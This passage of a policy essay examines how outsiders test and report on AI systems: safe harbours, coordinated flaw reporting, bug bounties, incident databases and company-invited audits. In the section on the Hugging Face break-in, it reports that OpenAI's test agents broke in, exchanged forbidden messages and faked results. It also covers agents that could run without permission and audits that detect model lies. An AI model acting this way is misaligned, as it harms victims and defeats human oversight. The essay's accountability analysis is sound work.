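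The same policies let OpenAI make case-by-case exceptions for "specific partners", taking into account who the partner is and what it proposes to do. These exceptions don't protect anyone OpenAI would rather not have as a partner. The safe harbour was meant to supplement this kind of access, where the company chooses who gets it.

Many leading companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In February 2025 Stanford HAI found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. None appears to have adopted the full proposal since then.

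### Criminals who claim to be researchers

Companies have a serious objection to the technical safe harbour. A person testing whether a chatbot will help to make a weapon and a person who wants to make one may type the same words. If the company has to leave both accounts open while it investigates, the second person may get what they need, and the company can't take it back if it later finds bad faith.

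Taking users' word that they are researchers would be a poor way to identify honest testers. Suppose that 10,000 accounts trigger a company's alarm for dangerous requests in a month, and that 200 of them belong to honest testers. If all 200 testers say they are researchers, and so do a tenth of the other 9,800 users, the company will receive 1,180 such claims, and about five in six will be false.

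The objection is much weaker against the legal safe harbour. A lawsuit comes after the event, so a company loses very little by promising not to sue people who kept to the rules. The promise would not protect a criminal who broke them, and few people who want to build a weapon worry about being sued for breach of contract.

Judging conduct afterwards also works for account access if the company may suspend a user first and review the case later. This would cut off dangerous users, though honest testers would still lose time. The review would need a short deadline and a reviewer from outside the company. Otherwise the company could keep an inconvenient tester out until the story was no longer news.

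Registration in advance deals better with false claims. If sponsors in the example checked everyone and wrongly approved one in 50 of the 980 impostors, only about 20 would get through. But if half of the 200 honest testers had no sponsor, 100 of them would lose their protection. Southen, an artist working outside any university, might have been among them.

Registration would also affect the results. A company that can recognise a researcher's key could give that researcher better answers than ordinary customers get. Even if the company is honest, the researcher would be testing a programming interface, which can differ from the app. Longpre and colleagues admit that a company could undermine the system by accepting only a few sponsors or leaving out the critical ones.

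### The conditions in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues support a safe harbour but attach tighter conditions. Testers would have to follow disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information, and otherwise obey the law. The safe harbour would protect them from both lawsuits and suspensions, but they would have to show that they had met the conditions, if necessary after a dispute had begun.

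These conditions answer part of the objection, because a person who used a dangerous answer to hurt somebody could not meet them. But a company can't use them to decide which accounts to leave open when an alarm goes off, so it would still have to rely on a quick review or a sponsor.

Brundage and colleagues also worry that if a hired auditor wrongly approves a dangerous product, a badly drafted law might protect both the auditor and the company from liability to the people the product harms. This concern applies less to reporters, who usually publish faults and don't certify that products are safe. A law could protect people who report faults without giving the same protection to those who sell assurances of safety.

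Companies could begin offering a safe harbour without a new law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies could state on their websites that testing is permitted, name a contact for reports, and promise not to retaliate. They want such promises to cover a wide range of harms, not only security flaws.

### Whether an undercover reporter could qualify

The Wall Street Journal's tests of Meta's chatbots illustrate how these conditions might apply. The testers posed as 13-year-olds on some accounts, but they took no private data from other users, and the newspaper shared its findings with Meta before publication.

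False ages would not have to disqualify testers. A company that waives the terms that obstruct research could also waive its rule on accurate registration, though it would need to say so plainly. The conditions also seem to require only that the company publish its rules, not that testers announce themselves, so a reporter could follow the rules in secret.

Advance registration would be far harder, because a company that knows which accounts belong to the Journal can watch them or change how its product responds. A university or press organisation could keep a sealed, dated record of the accounts and the purpose of the test. The company would learn of the record only if it suspended one of the accounts or threatened to sue. The reporter could then prove that the test was not an excuse made up after being caught. But using that proof would reveal the investigation, so a reporter might prefer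 to lose the account and say nothing.

The 90-day wait could also conflict with journalism. Reporters normally ask a company for comment before publishing, but they don't let it choose the date, and parents would want to know at once if a chatbot was having sexual conversations with children. Longpre and colleagues apply the delay to the details of a flaw. If a company interpreted that narrowly, a newspaper could report what the chatbot did and hold back any method that would help others repeat it. If the company applied the delay to the whole story, few editors would accept those terms.

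A tester's motives could also be disputed. Longpre and colleagues start from a Justice Department definition under which good-faith research must be done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and the results must be used mainly to promote safety or security. The Journal's work arguably fits, even though the newspaper also sells subscriptions. The New York Times would have more difficulty meeting the definition, because it was collecting evidence for its own lawsuit. A rule based only on conduct would protect both newspapers, but if motives counted, companies could easily exclude anyone who stood to gain from finding a fault.

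None of these proposals would have protected whoever gave Meta's internal standards to Reuters. Brundage and colleagues exclude people who take sensitive information, and the promises that Longpre and colleagues drafted cover product tests, not leaks from inside the company.

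## A common system for reporting AI flaws

A safe harbour would protect testers from punishment, but they would still need somewhere to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the arrangements for reporting AI flaws lag far behind those for software security. Testers often don't know what to report, when, or to whom. Many tell nobody, and others tell only one company, even though its competitors' products may have the same flaw.

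Ruth Appel, one of the paper's 34 authors, explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that systems trained on similar data or built in similar ways can share flaws. In the same piece, Shayne Longpre says testers either email a company discreetly and get no result, or shame it on social media. Neither approach ensures the company fixes the problem.

The paper proposes three practices borrowed from software security. Testers would file a standard report and follow rules of conduct much like those in the safe-harbour proposal. Companies would open reporting programmes that accept safety problems as well as security bugs, and offer testers a safe harbour. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected. The authors include people from Google and Microsoft, and from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run reporting programmes for other companies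 and could gain business from this proposal.

### A report about a wrong dose

Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot how many millilitres of a syrup contain a 5-milligram dose. Each millilitre contains 2 milligrams of the drug, so the right answer is 2.5. The chatbot sometimes confuses the two units and answers 5, which would double the dose. The pharmacist asks the same question in 60 new conversations and gets the wrong answer 18 times.

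The table fills in a report on this case, using the fields listed by Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

| Field | The pharmacist's entry |
|---|---|
| System | The chatbot's name and the model version shown on the screen |
| Time | The date and time of each conversation |
| Description | Confuses milligrams with millilitres when converting a dose |
| How to reproduce it | The exact question, asked in a new conversation |
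| Policy violated | The company's published rule on medical advice |
| Tags | Health; physical harm; other chatbots may be affected |
| Frequency | 18 wrong answers out of 60 |

The frequency makes this report far more useful than a screenshot, which can't show whether a fault recurs. Eighteen out of 60 is 30%, and with a sample of that size, the true rate for this question is probably between 20% and 42%.

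In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a working version of the form, which they designed after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. People filing a report first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form does not accept the report and directs them to the proper authorities. Otherwise, they must fill in only six fields, though they can fill in up to 30 if they have more information. AI companies told the designers they need to know which version the tester used, in which country, and whether the tester reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most existing forms collect only the model's name.

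### Who learns of the flaw, and when

Under the proposal, the pharmacist would send the report to the coordination centre. The centre would forward it to the chatbot's maker and to businesses that build on the same model, such as a health app. It would also alert any relevant government agency and other developers whose chatbots might make the same mistake. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests letting recipients subscribe to tags, so a medicines regulator could receive every report tagged "health". The public would find out last, after a delay set by the centre.

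The company could ask the centre for more time to finish a repair. If the company did nothing, the centre could not order it to act, at least as Longpre and Appel describe the centre's role, but it could put pressure on the company by publishing the report once the delay ran out. The other recipients wouldn't have to wait. The health app could block questions about doses the same afternoon.

The public probably shouldn't have to wait in this case either. Knowing about the syrup error would hardly help an attacker, but it would lead a careful parent to check the label. Delaying disclosure protects users when the details would help attackers more than potential victims and the company can fix the flaw in the meantime, as with a bug that lets a stranger read other customers' conversations. When knowing about a flaw would let users protect themselves, keeping it secret mainly protects the company.

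Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, adopted in August 2026. For a security flaw that criminals could exploit and the company could fix, Transluce generally warns the company first and publishes within 60 days. It agrees to wait longer only if the company is making a real effort to fix the flaw. For bad behaviour, such as flattering users or mishandling a mental-health crisis, it decides case by case whether to give any warning. It considers whether the company could fix the problem, whether it is likely to do so soon, and whether publicity would help customers choose a safer product. It may also give no warning to companies that offer testers no safe harbour or have a record of retaliating against them.

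### Deadlines and newspapers

People in software security had the same argument. Companies wanted unlimited time to fix bugs, while researchers suspected that some would never fix them unless forced. Publication deadlines largely settled the dispute. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which relays reports between researchers and software makers, normally publishes flaws after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team after 90. With a deadline, nobody has to judge whether the company is being careful or stalling. Disclosure greatly sped up the release of fixes, according to research cited by Longpre and colleagues.

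The method works less well for AI. A programmer can often remove a software bug completely, but retraining a chatbot may only make a bad answer rarer. A developer also can't recall every copy of a model that people have downloaded. A deadline may therefore pass without a full fix, and the tester may have to withhold dangerous details permanently.

Reporters, by contrast, ask the company for comment and publish when the story is ready. The request is meant to make the story accurate and fair, but it can also lead the company to fix the flaw, as Meta did after the Wall Street Journal and Reuters each approached it about its chatbots. Both newsrooms chose their own publication dates.

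One clear advantage of the coordinated system over the press is that it warns other companies. Reporters normally contact only the companies they are writing about, so a competitor with the same fault may learn of it from the newspaper. The press is better at reaching customers quickly. Since July 2025, Project Zero has tried a compromise that might suit both. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces that it has done so and names the product, but withholds the technical details until later. An AI tester could likewise warn the public about a chatbot's behaviour while withholding any method for exploiting it.

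### What companies accept

The proposal would require a large change in company policy. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 96 had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 mentioned problems specific to AI. The table shows how often those companies' policies accepted or excluded some common types of problem.

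| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up information) | 1 | 6 |

The pharmacist's report would fall in a category that companies often exclude. Eight companies justified some exclusions by saying the problem had no demonstrable impact, and seven by saying the model was behaving as expected. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the session of the person who tries it and may be impossible to prevent completely. That argument is reasonable when an adult tricks a chatbot into being rude, but it fails for the syrup, because the answer a parent gets affects the child who takes the medicine.

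Companies also have a practical reason not to pay for every wrong answer. Bug bounties suit faults that a company can fix once, but a chatbot could keep making mistakes indefinitely. Companies can still accept reports without paying for them. Anthropic's public bounty policy, dated May 2026, excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations but gives an email address for reporting safety problems. Google's AI bounty also excludes jailbreaks and other content problems, though Google encourages people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

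OpenAI went somewhat further in March 2026 with a public bounty for safety problems. It covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks a customer's AI agent, if the attacks work at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. The wrong dose might qualify if the pharmacist could suggest a specific remedy.

Companies publish little about what happens to these reports. OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 409 issues since April 2023, according to Particle News' *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty to catch AI abuse*, and SecurityWeek put Google's total payments for AI bugs at more than $430,000 by October 2025. Both figures cover only reports that earned rewards, and don't show how many reports the companies received or rejected, or how many harmful answers they corrected.

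### Bounties that require silence

The largest rewards for jailbreaks come from private programmes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of questions, if it extracts detailed information about biological threats. In July 2026 OpenAI made a similar programme permanent and doubled its top reward to $50,000.

Anthropic's participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them from revealing any jailbreak they find, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. Secrecy is sensible while a jailbreak still works, and even after Anthropic fixes it, it might work on another company's model. But the agreement also seems to prevent participants from warning that other company, which is the failure the coordination centre is meant to correct.

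Anthropic's public bounty is less restrictive on this point. Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. It asks them not to discuss a flaw in its own systems publicly until they have written confirmation, but the bounty sets no deadline of its own for giving that confirmation. A researcher whose report goes unanswered would therefore have to choose between staying silent and breaking the rules.

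### Incident databases

The public can look up some failures in incident databases. The AI Incident Database, where anyone may submit a case, had reached incident number 1,697 by September 2026. Four of the five latest entries on its front page that month came from news stories and one from a prosecutor's press release. One of the stories, about a Kansas police officer who used licence-plate readers to track his wife, was almost four years old.

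*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains why so many incidents are missing. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and report it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and decide that it fits their definitions. If an incident had an even chance of passing each of these six stages, only one in 64 would be included. A parent who gave a child too much syrup might never suspect the chatbot, and if the child recovered, no journalist would hear of it.

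The entries that get through are a skewed sample. They mostly come from English-language media, and one person may submit many of the articles about an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes a prolific contributor who said they stopped looking when the articles offered nothing new or when they ran out of time. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that large, English-speaking companies are overrepresented, so a ranking of companies by number of incidents would partly measure press attention.

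Slow harms are particularly easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that every one had come through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. A child who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot rarely produces an event that any of them would record. Flaw reports could fill part of this gap because testers can file them before anyone is hurt, but they couldn't show how common a harm is.

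### Government and industry channels

Government reporting channels are mostly designed for cybersecurity. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a form for organisations' cyber incident reports with at least 18 compulsory fields. The CERT Coordination Center accepts reports of security flaws in AI software. Neither is an obvious place to report bad medical advice from a chatbot.

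In December 2025 the United States had no national database of AI incidents, and the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, called for one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). PolicySoup's bill-tracker page *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* lists a bill introduced in June 2026 that had not moved past a House committee. Some laws already require AI developers to report serious incidents, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent break-ins by AI agents from researchers, government testers and the companies involved.

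In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that independent reporting should also cover freely available models and AI agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

Technology companies are designing their own reporting channel. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes a draft published in August by a group that includes Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. Organisations would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses, and the alliance would analyse the reports and notify those affected. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the draft offers no legal protection to companies that hand over damaging details. The system resembles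 the proposed coordination centre, but it is meant for organisations sharing their own incidents and not for outsiders, such as a pharmacist with a complaint about another organisation's chatbot.

FLARE-AI is the closest thing to a common system for reporting AI flaws. It can prepare one report for many companies, databases and agencies. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026, and that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

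### Objections to a common system

Easier reporting could overwhelm companies with bad reports. The open-source software project curl stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after a flood of poor submissions, many written by AI. Anthropic's bounty policy requires a working demonstration and lets the company close false or theoretical reports written by AI. Longpre and colleagues answer that a structured form makes reports easier to sort and reproduce. That should help with vague complaints, but AI can fill in a structured form too. Sending each report to many recipients could also multiply the problem, since 1,000 worthless reports sent to 12 organisations would give people 12,000 to read. Longpre and colleagues accept that people could abuse the distribution system unless it has proper access controls.

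People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. FLARE-AI's definition includes behaviour that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy", and almost anyone can find an implicit policy to support their complaint. The Oversight Board saw Claude's refusal to make a flyer criticising Xi Jinping as a possible fault, while others might see it as a sensible precaution. Longpre and colleagues concede that such judgements depend on values. They prefer to accept every kind of report and sort them afterwards, so that a narrow definition doesn't exclude an important flaw. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, an independent panel settled disputes between testers and the non-profit institute whose model they were testing. A permanent centre could use a similar panel, though this would add to its costs.

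The Frontier Model Forum (2026) raises a related concern that treating information sharing, incident reporting and emergency response as one task can produce a system too broad to act on. FLARE-AI partly avoids this by sending different kinds of report to different recipients. A company hearing about the syrup needs to correct an answer, but a company whose agent has broken into a hospital's computers needs to stop it immediately, and a form with a 60-day deadline would be too slow for that.

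Nobody has settled who would pay for the centre. It would clearly save testers time, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Companies would have to pay staff to read the reports, and small developers would find it harder to connect their systems to a shared one. Piao and colleagues cite research showing that bug bounties often cost less than finding the same kinds of flaw internally. But that research is about software security, where a company can usually tell when it has fixed something.

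The most serious objection is that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to criminals. FLARE-AI's designers responded by not storing reports centrally and letting each tester choose the recipients. This removes the central target, but every recipient still has a copy that could leak. A tester who finds a way to get weapons advice out of several chatbots might do better to send the full details only to the affected developers and a general warning to everyone else. The syrup report contains nothing that needs hiding, so it could go to every recipient at once.

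## Investigators let in by the company

A flaw report can show what an AI system did, but the company usually holds the records that explain why. Companies sometimes choose outsiders to examine those records, and the arrangement can also give the company control over what the outsiders publish.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the conditions they worked under.

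### OpenAI's conditions

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took part under a contract with METR. On 28 July METR had called for companies to log serious misbehaviour by their agents and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the companies' own work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR and OpenAI reached their agreement the next day. OpenAI let the researchers in voluntarily, and the break-in did not even trigger California's incident-reporting rule, as Goyal and colleagues point out.

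The agreement covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release any of them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they actively hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six questions, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The answer to the seventh could shift some of the blame onto the test's makers, but the question was reasonable. The makers estimate that 30–40% of the test's target programs cannot be broken into in the way the task requires, and the researchers concluded that impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat.

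The researchers were going to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any further data.

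The investigators also couldn't query the main model, an unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it after the incident. The investigators could read what the model had done, but they couldn't change its instructions to see whether it would do the same again.

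METR took no payment from OpenAI. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It removed background on how the main model was trained and used, some figures about the agents' records, and part of one agent's name, all for intellectual-property reasons. The researchers had quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

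### What the access made possible

Hugging Face could examine activity on its own servers, and any customer could test GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that accounted for the other 5% or so of the agents. Neither would have shown the agents' goals, but the investigators could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked and, to a lesser extent, to steal the answers. They also found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

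At least 96 of the records, about 7%, contained results that agents had deliberately faked. All the fakes found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI's choice of evidence could have distorted these findings. On the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in a draft that this collection was incomplete, and OpenAI responded with a much larger one. The researchers then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and checked whether the new collection included the agents that had sent them. From this they estimated that the agents in the collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The messages also came from OpenAI, but it would have been difficult for the company to leave out many agents without creating a mismatch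 between the two sets of data.

### What the researchers could not check

Many of the records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI's free credits were for that model, which had taken part in the break-in. It made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and once missed a large amount of data. It also tended to accept the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It once described an agent's malicious conduct without making clear that the conduct was deceptive. When the researchers had the model check this account, it suggested that the account might be too harsh on the agent, since other agents had approved the plan.

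Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had lied. They are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand.

The agreement also excluded from the review how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had reached, and whether the company's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It left out three topics that METR had originally proposed: whether the intrusion was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model would probably care more about these than about the order of events in July.

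OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that day, and the end date because that was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The end date is consistent with Hugging Face's account. But OpenAI had already said publicly that agents were exchanging unauthorised messages during training in May, and that they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

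The cut-off also weakened the evidence from within the agreed period. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the system to alter or delete them. The researchers thought this was unlikely to have happened, but they could not check because they had no records from the later days.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day the outside researchers published theirs. OpenAI's report showed that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The researchers had not seen that report before it came out, and their agreement did not let them verify it. OpenAI's reasons for choosing the dates don't explain why it excluded its safeguards and its own investigation from the list of questions.

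### How much access an audit needs

The researchers at OpenAI had internal records, a great deal of computing power and very little time. An auditor negotiating with a company would want to know which of these to ask for first. In an experiment published on 25 November 2026, Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho varied access to the model's internals, the number of queries and computing power, and measured how much each improved an audit.

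For each task, the researchers trained a small neural network to act as the auditor. They measured its computing power by its number of parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's final answer. The next level added the model's numerical confidence in that answer. Higher levels revealed the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the input and the answer, starting with the layer nearest the answer.

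| Audit task | Models tested | Queries | Auditor's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. Its fairness gap, as Goyal and colleagues define it, is the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people, ignoring the sign:

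fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

Suppose a lender's model approves 30 of 50 applicants from group A and 21 of 50 from group B. The approval rates are 0.60 and 0.42, so the gap is 0.18. This gap does not account for differences in the applicants' income or debts, so it does not by itself prove discrimination.

The example also shows why the number of queries matters. An auditor who could submit only two applications from each group would get an approval rate of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, so the measured gap could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. With 50 applications from each group, the possible gaps are 0.02 apart.

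The experiment supported this. When the auditor's network was reasonably large, more queries cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An error of 0.10 would be more than half the lender's gap, so queries and computing power mattered. Access added little because the gap depends only on the model's answers, which the auditor could already see.

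In the manipulation task, the auditor had to spot a company that was cheating. When the auditor asked about one input, the company sometimes returned the model's answer to a similar input from the opposite category. For example, when asked about a rejected applicant, a lender could return the model's approval of a similar person. The answer looks plausible because the model did produce it, though for someone else.

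The researchers scored the auditor by how often it would rate a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect auditor scores 1. An auditor that saw only final answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it made and however large its network was. Seeing the model's confidence added 0.08 on average, and seeing the hidden layer nearest the answer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it retained details of the input that later layers had lost. Together these gains bring the average to roughly 0.69, well above guessing but far from reliable. Making more than about 100 queries per model hardly helped.

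The lie-detection task used four downloadable language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. On the same scoring scale, access to one hidden layer raised the auditor's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 3,000 conversations but no hidden layers scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 for one with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98.

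The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure changed its usual answer, two of the detectors did no better than guessing. Extra data often made the detectors slightly worse at spotting new kinds of lie, perhaps because they had learned too much about one kind. Giving an auditor deep access therefore doesn't show that the auditor can tell when the model lies.

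These results should not be used to set access rules for commercial products. The fairness and manipulation tasks used small classifiers that the researchers built themselves, with only five numbers as input. The fairness auditor was trained on 1,155 other models whose gaps the researchers already knew, and nobody auditing ChatGPT has a comparable training set. The lie-detection task used realistic models but prepared test questions. The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that a company that refuses to open up its model could sometimes compensate by allowing far more queries, but that for some audits this would not work at all.

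### Embedded evaluators and outside testers

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for long periods. Goyal and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of a partnership with Accenture, a large consultancy, on embedded evaluation.

METR's six days at OpenAI show why a longer stay could help. The researchers expanded and revised their report substantially after each return visit. "PHASEONE", a word in many of the agents' messages, had seemed to refer to a stage of a project, but on the third visit the researchers learned that it was part of an agent's name. A team that arrives after an incident also depends on what the company recorded and kept. Evaluators already in the building might have seen the warning signs that OpenAI missed, or at least been able to say who had received them.

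Investigators with inside access can also test models that no customer can use. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an assessment in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large operation of this kind from an active investigation. Investigators limited to released products could not have reached either conclusion.

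But embedded evaluators will always be few, and they see the company from the inside. The broadcasters who tested chatbots' answers about the news worked in 14 languages, and the Instacart study needed dozens of shoppers looking at the same shop at the same time. A small team in a company's offices would struggle to do either. Outside testers also choose subjects that the company would rather avoid, and they can repeat one another's work without permission.

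Testers with ordinary-user access can also check whether customers get the same product as the evaluators, which insiders can't easily confirm. In the manipulation experiment, an auditor who saw only final answers could not detect cheating because it had nothing to compare them with. A hundred customers asking the same question from their own accounts could provide a comparison, although normal variation in a chatbot's answers would make small differences hard to interpret.

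Embedded evaluation makes the most sense for questions that investigators can't answer from a product's outputs, such as why an agent misbehaved or whether the company ignored a warning. Testing whether a chatbot gives worse financial advice to women mostly requires many queries, which outsiders can run if the company's terms allow it.

### Trade secrets

Companies have a good reason to limit how many people see their models and records. Training methods are expensive to develop, and a rival that learned them could save much of that cost. The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations given access. If each one had a 2% chance of leaking something each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 10% with five organisations and about 64% with 50.

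Attackers already target the people who test AI systems. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

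Having evaluators work on the company's premises reduces the danger of leaks, because the most sensitive material can stay on the company's own computers, but it does not settle what they may write about that material. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. That right covered far more than trade secrets, because almost everything in an investigation of an internal failure is non-public, even an embarrassing email that would not help a competitor build a better model.

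A narrower agreement would list what the company may remove, such as training methods, unfixed security flaws, and personal data. Someone both sides trust could settle disputes over whether a passage is covered by the list.

### Future invitations and the right to publish

Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with the AI companies that invite it in. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns influenced some of their decisions on drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their main claims and conclusions.

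The second worry goes beyond self-interest, because the public would learn less if companies stopped inviting anyone. But readers can't tell which sentences the researchers softened. OpenAI also commented on more than redaction, and the researchers changed structure, emphasis and tone as well as making corrections.

Some readers thought this disqualified the report. One commenter on the LessWrong forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", since OpenAI could withdraw its free credits or refuse access next time. The commenter wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested compelling companies by law if they would not agree. Another thought the report was limited but much better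 than having only the company's account.

The first commenter is right about the arrangement but goes too far about the result. The report contains findings that any company would be reluctant to publish, and the researchers questioned their data until OpenAI provided more. The report is good evidence about what the agents did in July, but weak evidence about OpenAI's own conduct, which the researchers had agreed not to examine.

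Embedded evaluators could be even more dependent on the company. A team that spends a year in a company's offices may come to like the people it is assessing, and the evaluators' employer may want the contract renewed. A fixed term that the company can't cut short would help, as would payment from a fund that the company doesn't control, but evaluators would still be tempted to soften their criticism of people they see every day.

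METR has tried to limit a company's influence over publication without giving up access. For the OpenAI report, it tried to agree with OpenAI on how to describe each removal. If they could not agree on how to describe an important one, the report would open with a statement that the company was withholding important information, without revealing what it was.

The terms of METR's assessment of the four companies were stronger in one respect, since METR did not ask the companies to approve its report. It sent them a draft a week before publication as notice, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But any company could have withdrawn partway through, and each could remove non-public information about itself. METR mentioned removals only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that several interesting supporting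 details were removed without mention.

Evaluators would be better off if the contract set a publication date, required a visible mark wherever the company had removed something, and let the company publish a reply. The company could still correct factual errors before that date. Goyal and colleagues cite an October 2026 Reuters report on a dispute over what independent reviews of AI companies would make public. As long as access is voluntary, a company that dislikes an evaluator's terms can choose another evaluator or none. Evaluators will have more bargaining power if customers, insurers or the law require the company to be evaluated.

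## Audits required by law

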